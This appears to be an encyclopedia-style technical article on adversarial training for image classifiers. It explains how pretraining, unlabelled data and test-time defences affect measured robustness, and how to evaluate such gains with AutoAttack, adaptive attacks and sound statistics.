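# Adding pretraining, unlabelled data and test-time transformations to adversarial training: how much robustness they gain

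## Adversarial training and the three things added to it

Adversarial training is a method for making a classifier, usually an image classifier, resistant to small deliberate changes in its input. At every step of training, an algorithm alters the training images to raise the model's error, and the model learns from the altered images. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, counted it among the few defences that stronger attacks had not defeated. But on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the best-known early adversarially trained model still misclassified more than half of the attacked test images. Researchers have tried to improve on this by adding a network already trained on other data, extra images without human labels, or a step that changes each image just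 before the model classifies it.

### Adversarial examples and budgets

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network that correctly classified 99.2% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST test set. After a single small computed change to each image, its accuracy fell to 6.4%.

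Such numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how much the attacker could change the image. The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest allowed distance between the original image and the altered one. The most common choice on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the l-infinity norm, which measures the distance between two images by the largest change to any single value. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. An image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the range runs from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower all 3,072 values at once, each by at most 8 of the 255 steps, or about 3% of the range. A stored value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 anything from 0 to 11, because values can't go below 0. Papers write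 this budget as 8, 8/255 or, rounded, 0.031.

The l2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. An l2 budget of 0.5, also common on CIFAR-10, lets an attacker move one colour value by half its range or every value by a little over 2/255 of its range. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of pretrained image models, uses an l1 budget of 75, enough to move 75 values from one end of their range to the other. It also uses budgets of 2 in l2 and 4/255 in l-infinity.

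All of these budgets only roughly approximate the set of changes that leave a picture showing the same thing. For example, a shift in hue can leave a photograph recognisable and still fall far outside an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss $L$ small, where the loss measures how wrong the model's answer is for an image $x$ with label $y$. Mądry and colleagues put a maximum inside that average:

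$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is an attack that finds, for each image, the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer minimum is training, which chooses weights that keep the average of those worst losses small.

Nobody knows how to solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, since the loss has many separate peaks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it by repeating one step:

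$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)$$

In the earlier example, the red value was 120. With a budget of 8 and a step size $\alpha$ of 2, the settings Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, PGD starts from a random point within the budget, say 125. It then uses the sign of the gradient to move each colour value in the direction that raises the loss. If the sign is positive, 125 becomes 127. A second positive step would give 129, which is outside the budget, so the projection $\Pi$ puts it back to 128. PGD changes the other 3,071 values by the same rule at the same time. After seven steps, the training algorithm feeds the altered image to the network with its original label and updates the weights as in ordinary training. Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so training takes much more computation. *A Guide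 to Robust Generalization* gives a factor of about ten for a ten-step attack.

Adversarial training uses seven steps of PGD, a crude search, to approximate the worst case. Mądry and colleagues found some evidence that this is good enough. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. Later attacks did better by a few points on this model.

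The resulting network classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 45.8% of them after a 20-step PGD attack.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed the main alternative, TRADES. They started from an exact split. A model can fail on an attacked image because it already fails on the clean one (natural error), or because it gets the clean image right but the image lies so near the boundary between two classes that an allowed change carries it across (boundary error). The robust error is the sum of the two. TRADES has one term for each:

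$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's list of class probabilities, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two such lists differ. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises the model when its prediction changes under attack, whether or not the prediction was right. The second term doesn't use the label $y$, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images.

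The weight $\beta$ sets the exchange rate between the two aims. Zhang and colleagues trained a fairly small network on CIFAR-10 at several values and attacked each version with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031:

| $\beta$ | Correct on clean images | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The exchange gets worse as $\beta$ rises. Going from 2 to 5 costs 3.5 points on clean images and buys 2.4 under attack.

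### What a robust accuracy figure means

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy would ideally be the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Testing every perturbation is infeasible because, even in whole steps, a budget of 8 allows up to 17 settings for each of an image's 3,072 values. Researchers instead run attacks and report the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack they tried.

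If an attack finds a perturbation that fools the model, the model is certainly not robust on that image, but if it finds none, a better attack might. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) points out that it may give a false sense of security.

Croce and Hein showed how loose the bound can be by re-testing 49 published models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no hand-tuning. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model. The drop was modest for the sounder defences, from 47.04% to 44.04% for the model of Mądry and colleagues and from 56.43% to 53.08% for TRADES, but it exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models. One defence with a reported 66.9%, second in the CIFAR-10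 comparison only to another broken model, had only 26.93% under AutoAttack.

Attacks give an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, and a mathematical proof can sometimes give a lower bound. Croce and Hein mention an MNIST model with a verified robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Its accuracy under their attacks was 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within a percentage point. When they wrote, provable methods were not yet competitive with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and comparisons there relied on attacks.

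### Why adversarial training leaves room for improvement

The strongest CIFAR-10 model in that 2020 comparison reached 59.53% robust accuracy. The ceiling is probably below 100%, because some images altered within the budget also fool people. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), summarising earlier work on larger models and datasets, puts the plateau near 90%. A shortage of data seems to account for a good part of the remaining gap of roughly 30 points.

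Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found that an adversarially trained network had enough capacity to fit the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly even under attack, but reached only 47% accuracy on attacked test images. To explain this gap, they analysed a deliberately simple problem.

Each data point is a list of $d$ numbers and belongs to one of two classes, labelled +1 and −1. One class is centred at $\theta^*$ and the other at $-\theta^*$, where each coordinate of $\theta^*$ has a size of about 1. A data point is its class centre plus random noise, whose standard deviation in each coordinate is a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. With $d$ = 10,000, that is ten times the constant, so a single coordinate carries little information about the class.

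Suppose a learner gets one labelled point, multiplies it by its label to get a vector $w$, and classifies any new point by the sign of its inner product with $w$. The true signal adds about 1 per coordinate to this inner product, always in the right direction, for a total of about $d$. The noise terms vary in sign and largely cancel, so their sum is smaller than $d$. One example is therefore enough, with high probability, for an error of at most 1% on clean data.

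An attacker who can move every coordinate by up to $\epsilon$ does best by pushing each one against the sign of the matching entry of $w$. This lowers the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of $w$'s entries, so no terms cancel. Since $w$ came from one noisy point, its entries are about $d^{1/4}$ in size, ignoring constants, and the score drops by about $\epsilon \cdot d \cdot d^{1/4}$. This drop exceeds the signal $d$ once $\epsilon$ passes roughly $d^{-1/4}$, which is 0.1 when $d$ is 10,000.

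Averaging $n$ labelled points keeps the signal and shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so the attacker's total shrinks by the same factor. That total drops below $d$ when $n$ is larger than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

A better learning algorithm could not manage with much less. Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, any learning algorithm has an expected robust error close to one half, no better than a classifier that always gives the same answer. So few examples give only a rough estimate of the centres, and a shift within the budget is enough to make the two classes look alike to a learner that has only those examples. For a fixed $\epsilon$, the number of examples needed for robust accuracy therefore has to grow with the square root of the dimension, while one example is still enough for clean accuracy.

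The size of the gap depends on the data, and photographs do not follow a Gaussian distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a problem in which every coordinate is either +1 or −1. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough. They suspect that this is why MNIST, whose images are almost purely black and white, is so much easier to defend. The same rounding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did, which fits the Gaussian result.

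Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that the additional examples needed in the Gaussian problem can be unlabelled, which makes them easier to obtain.

Adversarial training is also prone to overfitting. Longer training rarely hurts results on new images in ordinary deep learning, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that it does in adversarial training. Their CIFAR-10 model reached its highest robust accuracy, 56.8%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, halfway through training. By the end, robust accuracy had fallen to 48.6%, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. The same thing happened on four datasets, under l-infinity and l2 budgets, and with TRADES. Rice and colleagues tried penalties on the size of the weights and several ways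 of distorting or mixing the training images, but none beat stopping early. Extra unlabelled images were the one exception. Results with them varied widely from one pass over the data to the next, but at selected points the model was better than with early stopping alone.

Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on clean images after adversarial training and 95.2% after ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example of how clean accuracy and robustness can conflict, in which a line is divided into stripes of width $\epsilon$ with alternating labels. A classifier that has learned the stripes perfectly makes no clean errors, but an attacker who can move a point by $\epsilon$ can always reach a stripe with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a clean error and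 a robust error of 50%, so it is more robust. The example exaggerates the conflict because the attack moves a point to where the other label is correct, whereas a change of 8/255 rarely turns a picture of a ship into a picture of anything else. On photographs, better features or more data may well recover some of the lost clean accuracy.

### Where each addition acts, and what counts as a gain

Adversarial training normally starts from random weights, but with pretraining it starts from the weights of a backbone, a network already trained on a large image collection, with a new classification layer on top. The training objective stays the same. Researchers hope the backbone supplies features that the network could not have learned from the smaller dataset.

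Adding unlabelled or generated images changes the training data over which the objective is averaged. Generated images are new pictures that a model produces to resemble the real ones. The second term of TRADES can use either kind without a label, but the first term needs a pseudo-label, which is a label that an already trained classifier assigns to the image.

A test-time step changes the input and leaves the weights and training data alone. If $T$ is the step, the system computes $f_\theta(T(x))$, whereas the static model, which is the classifier alone, computes $f_\theta(x)$. In purification, $T$ is meant to remove any attack from the image. Other systems make several copies of the image, each shifted differently, and average the classifier's predictions on them. An attacker who knows about the step will target the whole system, so a fair test needs an attack designed for that defence,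 which takes extra work when the step is random or has no usable gradient. Pretraining and extra data don't create this problem, because they still produce an ordinary network.

The gain from an addition is the model's robust accuracy with it minus its robust accuracy without it, at the same budget and under the strongest attack available against each version. Both accuracies are upper bounds, so their difference can be above or below the true gain. An attack that is too weak overstates the gain if it is used on the model with the addition, and understates it if it is used on the model without.

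Two cases show how differently reported gains can fare under later attacks. Carmon and colleagues trained a TRADES-style model with 500,000 unlabelled images and reported 62.5% robust accuracy, 6.1 points above the reported figure for TRADES. Under AutoAttack, both models scored about 3 points lower and the difference was 6.4 points. Separate groups trained the two models, so this difference only approximates a gain as just defined. Wu and colleagues published a purification defence in 2021 with a reported robust accuracy of 65.7%. Croce and colleagues measured its static model at 63.0%, which would make the gain 2.7 points. When they attacked the defence as a whole, it scored 61.0%, two points below the static model alone.

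## Fixing the baseline and the attack before measuring a gain

To measure a gain, an evaluator first fixes what the attacker may know and do, and measures the robustness of the model without the addition. The evaluator then attacks the model that has the addition at least as hard, checks both attacks for signs of failure, and compares the two versions on the same images. A mistake in any of these steps can produce an apparent gain of several points when there is no real one.

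### The attacker and the baseline

The evaluator first has to fix the norm and the budget, since a robustness claim only covers attacks within them. The evaluator also has to decide what the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends the assumption cryptographers make, that the attacker knows everything about how the defence works. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and hard to extract. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

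For a test-time step, the baseline is the static model. For pretraining or extra data, it must be a strong network of the same design that lacks only the addition. Rice and colleagues' model lost about 8 points of robust accuracy between its peak and the end of training, so almost any addition would look useful against a baseline trained to the end.

Published papers sometimes compare their defences against badly trained baselines. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, re-examined SABRE, a defence that processes each input before classifying it. The SABRE paper reported that attacks on an adversarially trained MNIST model succeeded more than 70% of the time at a perturbation budget of 0.3. The correct figure is about 11%, so the error inflated SABRE's apparent lead over adversarial training by roughly 60 percentage points.

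### AutoAttack on the static model

AutoAttack suits static models, which always give the same output for the same input and have gradients that an ordinary backward pass can compute. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that Croce and Hein designed to fix two weaknesses in the original.

One weakness of standard PGD is its fixed step size. Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with steps of twice the budget, long enough to cross the whole allowed range at once. At set checkpoints (iterations 22, 41, 57, 70 and so on out of 100), it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it resumes from the best point so far. The search therefore becomes finer as it proceeds, without needing to be tuned for each model.

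The other weakness is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the model's probability for the correct class. A network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If three classes have logits 5, 3 and 1, and the first is correct, $p_y$ is 0.87. Multiplying all logits by 10 changes none of the model's decisions, but $p_y$ becomes 0.999999998 and the gradient nearly vanishes. At larger scales the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

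Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), does not depend on the scale:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

The numerator is the correct class's logit minus the highest wrong-class logit, and the denominator is the highest logit minus the third-highest. In the example, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5 both before and after the multiplication.

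AutoAttack runs APGD first on the cross-entropy loss and then on a targeted form of DLR, which pushes the image towards one wrong class at a time, for nine classes (all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10). The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses the model's scores but no gradients. It tries random changes for up to 5,000 queries and keeps those that help. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

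Croce and Hein's results for three CIFAR-10 models show why one attack isn't enough to measure robustness. The second model is by Atzmon and colleagues and the third by Xiao and colleagues. All figures are percentages of test images still classified correctly.

| Model | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
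| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

On the first model, the three gradient-based attacks give nearly the same results. On the second, the cross-entropy attack barely works because the gradient is zero for almost every colour value. On the third, FAB finds no adversarial examples, and the attack that doesn't use gradients does best.

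Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test for a new defence and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. Its fixed settings make results from different groups comparable, which is partly why it is still used. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it to measure robustness on 1,024 validation images.

### Why a test-time step needs more

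RobustBench, a public benchmark that uses AutoAttack, excludes models that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimisation while classifying. Many test-time steps have at least one of these properties.

Pretraining, unlabelled data and test-time transformations can all cause gradient masking, in which the defence's gradients mislead the attack and the model looks more robust than it is. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found that seven of nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference relied on gradient masking. Attacks designed to get around the masking broke six of the seven completely and the other one partially.

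One of their tools deals with steps that have no usable gradient. Suppose a step $g$ rounds every colour value to the nearest tenth before the classifier $f$ receives the image. Moving a value from 0.52 to 0.53 leaves the rounded value at 0.5, so the gradient through $g$ is zero almost everywhere. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) applies the real step on the forward pass and a smooth substitute on the backward pass. The simplest substitute treats the step as if it had left the image alone:

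$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

An attack can replace the purifier $g$ with the identity on the backward pass because a purifier should return nearly the same picture, so $g(x) \approx x$. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more iterations, but the direction is good enough on average. When Athalye and colleagues also used the identity on the forward pass, the attack became much weaker or failed completely.

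The substitute is less accurate for a purifier that runs many optimisation steps. Croce and colleagues attacked one such defence by averaging the gradients at the intermediate images the purifier produced, which pushed all of those images towards a wrong answer.

Random steps need a different tool, because the gradient changes with every draw and one draw may point the wrong way. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages over the draws $t$ from the defence's distribution $\mathcal{T}$:

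$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}} f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}} \nabla_x f(t(x))$$

In practice the attacker averages a limited number of draws. Averaging twenty draws cuts the random part of the gradient by a factor of about 4.5 but takes twenty times the computation. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a purifier that adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. Robust accuracy was 69.0% when the attack used one draw and 56.0% when it used ten.

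Other attacks don't use the defence's gradients. A score-based attack such as Square uses only the model's class scores, and a decision-based attack such as RayS uses only the final label. The difference matters because a defence can distort the scores without changing any decisions. One defence that Croce and colleagues tested raises the classifier's confidence in its existing predictions, and robust accuracy under RayS was 66.6% with or without it.

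A transfer attack takes even less work. The attacker computes perturbations on the static model, where gradients work normally, and applies them to the defended system. If the perturbations still fool that system, the test-time step isn't removing them.

Croce and colleagues combine these tools in six recommendations for test-time defences:

1. Transfer attacks from the static model, and try other public models as the source too. Include perturbations that raised the loss without fooling the source model.
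2. Run score-based and decision-based attacks, and check that the defended system is more robust than the static model.
3. Attack the full defence with a strong gradient-based attack where possible. APGD with several losses and restarts was reliable in most of their cases.
4. Where gradients fail, add BPDA and try several substitutes for the backward pass.
5. Where anything is random, use EOT or fix the random seed at each attack step.
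6. Always try to build an attack for the particular defence, and expect it to be stronger than the ready-made ones.

There is no fixed procedure for following the last recommendation, and in Croce and colleagues' tests the best attack differed between defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) demonstrate how to follow it on thirteen defences. They read each paper for reasons the defence might still fail, then designed an attack around the most promising ones. They stress that a claim of improved robustness needs to be tested against a strong adaptive attack, and that breaking a defence does not prove its idea worthless.

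### How a transfer attack can pass on clean images

SODEF (Kang et al., 2021) shows how a small software detail can create a gain. It removes the last layer of a robust classifier and adds a layer that follows a differential equation towards a stable point. Nearby starting points should end up close together, so a small perturbation should fade. Kang and colleagues reported 57.76% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, against 53.69% for the TRADES model it was built on. They ran AutoAttack on SODEF directly and also tested SODEF on adversarial examples that AutoAttack had generated against the TRADES model.

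By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if the model already misclassifies it or if no attack succeeds. This doesn't affect the score of the model under attack, but it spoils a transfer test, which uses the returned images to attack a different model. In Croce and colleagues' test on 1,000 images, the TRADES model resisted AutoAttack on 539, and AutoAttack returned all of those unaltered. Croce and Hein measured a TRADES model's clean accuracy at 84.9%. At that rate, the model had already misclassified about 150 more images, which AutoAttack also returned unaltered. Roughly 690 of the 1,000 images used to attack SODEF were therefore clean.

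The remaining images were also weaker attacks than they could have been, because AutoAttack stops altering an image once the model misclassifies it. Some of the images therefore lie only just across the TRADES model's decision boundary, and a slightly different boundary in SODEF is enough to classify them correctly.

Croce and colleagues instead ran APGD for 100 iterations on every image with each of three losses. They kept the perturbations that raised the loss most, whether or not these fooled the TRADES model, and counted an attack as successful if any of them fooled SODEF.

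| Budget | Static TRADES model | SODEF, AutoAttack output transferred | SODEF, APGD output transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 in l-infinity | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
| 0.5 in l2 | 59.1% | 66.8% | 58.2% |

Against l-infinity attacks, an apparent gain of 7.0 points became a loss of 1.7. For a larger static model with 66.56% robust accuracy, Kang and colleagues had reported that SODEF raised accuracy to 71.28%. A proper transfer attack reduced that figure to 65.02%, and taking the worse result of the transfer attack and AutoAttack on each image reduced it to 64.20%. An attack designed for SODEF's differential equation might lower these figures further.

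### A flaw in AutoAttack's version for random defences

AutoAttack also has a version for randomised defences. It averages 20 gradients at each APGD step, and Square accepts a change only if it helps on average over 20 passes. This version leaves out FAB, because FAB's adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can make them fail.

Liu and colleagues found an error in how this version chooses its final images. The code accepts a perturbation as soon as the defence misclassifies it once. If a perturbation fools a randomised defence on one draw in five, it has a 20% chance of being accepted on a single check, but the defence will then classify it correctly four times out of five in the final evaluation. The code may never choose a stronger perturbation that would have fooled the defence four times out of five.

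Liu and colleagues changed the code to evaluate each candidate 20 times and keep the one with the lowest accuracy. They tested three diffusion purifiers under two norms. The measured robust accuracy fell in every case, by between 0.6 and 10.9 points, with the largest drop from 57.81% to 46.88%. They tried the correction only on diffusion purifiers, but the error could affect any defence whose output varies from one random draw to the next. Published scores from the uncorrected code are probably too high, by an amount that depends on how much the outputs vary.

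### Signs that an attack has failed

Some patterns in a table of results are nearly always a sign of a faulty attack:

- A one-step attack beats a many-step one. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves each value once, by the full budget. PGD with many smaller steps should do at least as well, and if it doesn't, it is probably stuck.
- An adaptive attack is weaker than an ordinary one. An attacker who knows the defence can always run the ordinary attack as well.
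- Robust accuracy is above clean accuracy. The attacker may leave any image unchanged, so the best attack can't leave a model more accurate than it was to begin with.
- Random noise or an attack without gradients finds perturbations that a gradient-based attack misses.
- A much larger budget makes little difference. At 0.5 in l-infinity, an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey, and no classifier should do better than guessing.

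SABRE's evaluation had several of these problems. The paper reported 92.66% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, and a 100-step PGD attack reduced accuracy less than single-step FGSM did. On a speech dataset, accuracy was 83.57% without an attack and 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. When Carlini gave GPT-4 a screenshot of the paper and the checklist he had written with colleagues, it identified two of these problems.

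The first cause was an unnecessary use of BPDA. SABRE's processing step had a usable gradient, but a line in the evaluation code replaced it with a cruder one. Removing that line reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at 8/255. SABRE's designers then added a rounding step whose gradient pointed away from adversarial examples. Carlini put BPDA back around that step, and the attack again succeeded every time on CIFAR-10, against a model he had trained himself. A third version rounded the input to eight levels, which made the gradient zero, so PGD made no progress and the defence appeared to be 90% robust. Leaving out the rounding while computing the attack reduced robust accuracy to 0%. In the fourth version, PGD raised accuracy to 100%, so Carlini reversed the direction of its steps, and accuracy dropped to 4%.

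A table without such signs can still come from a flawed evaluation. Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence can pass every check on their list, and that some of the strongest defences don't pass them all. They also recommend doubling the number of attack iterations. If the attack then succeeds on more images, the original run was too short.

### Sampling error and paired comparison

Even a perfect attack measures robust accuracy on a sample of images. If the true value is $p$ and the sample has $n$ images, the standard error is

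$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 60% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.5 points for 1,000 images and 0.5 points for the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000. For the smaller sample, two standard errors either side of 60% is a range of about 57% to 63%. Many gains in this field are smaller than that range.

If two models near 60% are tested on separate samples of 1,000, the standard error of their difference is about 2.2 points. Testing both on the same images usually narrows it a lot, because some images are easy for both models and some are hard for both. Those images cancel in the subtraction, and only the ones on which the models disagree count. If model A alone is right on a share $a$ of the images and model B alone on a share $b$, the difference is $b - a$ and its standard error is

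$$\sqrt{\frac{a + b - (b-a)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose models A and B are tested on the same 1,000 attacked images, and A gets 600 right while B gets 620. Only B is right on 40 of the images, and only A on 20. The difference is 2 points with a standard error of 0.8, so it is unlikely to be chance. If the models had been tested on separate samples of that size, the same difference would be less than one standard error. A paired comparison needs each model's result on every image, which two published percentages don't provide.

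If both figures come from the same images, whether SODEF's loss of 1.7 points (17 images in 1,000) is real depends on how many images the two models disagree on. If they disagree on 50, the standard error is 0.7 points and the loss is probably real. If they disagree on 200, the standard error is 1.4 points and the loss could easily be chance, but even then the 7-point gain is gone.

The formula accounts only for variation from the choice of test images. A randomised defence also varies between runs, by roughly 0.1 to 0.5 points for two of the defences Croce and colleagues measured. With pretraining or extra data, the two networks also come from separate training runs, and their random starting points add a difference that more test images would not remove.

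Test-time defences often take too much computation to evaluate on larger samples. One of Liu and colleagues' evaluations used 200 PGD steps, with 20 draws per step, on 1,024 larger photographs and took about seven days on eight graphics processors. At the same speed, 10,000 images would take more than two months.

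## Choosing a pretrained network and fine-tuning it adversarially

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pretrained network on a new task. In 2018, Kaiming He and colleagues argued that pretraining mostly saves time, because a network trained from random weights reaches about the same accuracy if trained long enough. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, found that this holds for clean accuracy but not for robust accuracy. Public repositories offer many ordinary pretrained networks, or backbones, but only a few robust ones, which were pretrained with attacked images. Researchers disagree about how much the choice between the two kinds matters.

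### The first result on CIFAR

Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained a network adversarially on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, shrunk to CIFAR's 32 × 32 pixels. They then trained the whole network adversarially for five epochs (passes over the training set) on CIFAR-10 or on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. The baseline was 100 epochs of adversarial training from random weights. They tested robustness with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

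| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.0% | 0.0% | 81.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, from random weights | 87.3% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Adversarial pretraining and fine-tuning | 87.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 33.5% |

Robust accuracy rose by 11.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.2 on CIFAR-100, with almost no change in clean accuracy.

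The attack was weaker than AutoAttack, which took 3 points off the reported figure for the network of Mądry and colleagues, so the robust accuracies are probably a few points too high. The baseline is a bigger worry, because it fitted the attacked training images perfectly but classified only 45.8% of the attacked test images correctly. That looks like the overfitting that Rice and colleagues described a year later. Their own CIFAR-10 model peaked at 56.8% without pretraining, though the training set-ups differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Five epochs of fine-tuning also leave much less time to overfit than the baseline's 100 epochs, so a good part of the 11.6-point gain may come from stopping early.

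Some of the robustness seems to come from the pretrained backbone. When Hendrycks and colleagues froze the weights pretrained on ImageNet and adversarially trained only the last layer, the network still reached robust accuracy of 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100, slightly more than the baselines. They also pretrained a smaller network without the 153 ImageNet classes most closely related to CIFAR-10, such as the many dog breeds, and robust accuracy fell by only 1.04 points. So the pretraining data doesn't need to include the same kinds of object as the target dataset.

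Pretraining helped only when it used untargeted attacks, which raise the loss in whatever direction works best. With targeted attacks, or with none, the network did not become substantially robust. This was early evidence that a backbone pretrained without attacks is a poor starting point for a robust classifier, at least when fine-tuning is short.

### Forty backbones on six small datasets

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* compares 40 backbones with between 5 and 90 million weights. Five are robust. Most of the others come from ordinary training on labelled images, and nine from self-supervised pretraining or from matching images with their captions. Each backbone went through fine-tuning with two losses, ordinary adversarial training and TRADES, under three protocols:

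- 50 epochs of training for the whole network
- 5 epochs of training for the whole network
- 50 epochs of training for a new linear classification layer only, with the backbone frozen

The six datasets are small, with about 1,000 to 7,000 training images each, and cover flowers, pets, cars, aircraft, mixed objects and satellite photographs of land use. There are 40 × 2 × 3 × 6 = 1,440 configurations. All training used l-infinity attacks at 4/255. The tests measured accuracy on clean images, under AutoAttack in each of three norms, and on images with common faults such as noise, blur and snow, giving 7,200 measurements.

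With 50 epochs for the whole network, the best backbone was ConvNeXt-base, a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the image), with ordinary pretraining on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. The best robust backbone came ninth. These are some of the places among the 80 combinations of backbone and loss:

| Place | Backbone, all with TRADES | Borda score | Sum score |
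|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ConvNeXt-base, ordinary, 22,000 classes | 2,281 | 19.79 |
| 2 | CoAtNet-2, ordinary, 12,000 then 1,000 classes | 2,127 | 18.74 |
| 4 | ConvNeXt-base, images and captions | 2,067 | 19.40 |
| 9 | ConvNeXt-base, robust, 1,000 classes | 1,974 | 16.63 |
| 10 | ConvNeXt-base, ordinary, 1,000 classes | 1,938 | 16.42 |

The Borda score comes from voting theory. The 80 combinations are ranked by accuracy for each of 30 pairs of a dataset and a test condition. A combination gets one point for every place it finishes above the bottom, so the maximum without ties is 30 × 79 = 2,370. The winner scored 2,281, which means it beat about 76 of its 79 rivals on average. The sum score adds up the 30 accuracies, each between 0 and 1, so a sum of 19.79 is an average accuracy of 66%.

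The Borda score rewards consistency but doesn't reflect margins. A lead of a tenth of a point counts as much as a lead of thirty if no rival lies in between. The sum score does reflect margins, but it mixes robustness with ordinary accuracy. Two of the five test conditions involve no attacker and can contribute up to 12 of the 30 points, so a network with no resistance to attacks could get a respectable sum. Neither score measures what pretraining itself gained, because the benchmark has no networks trained from scratch.

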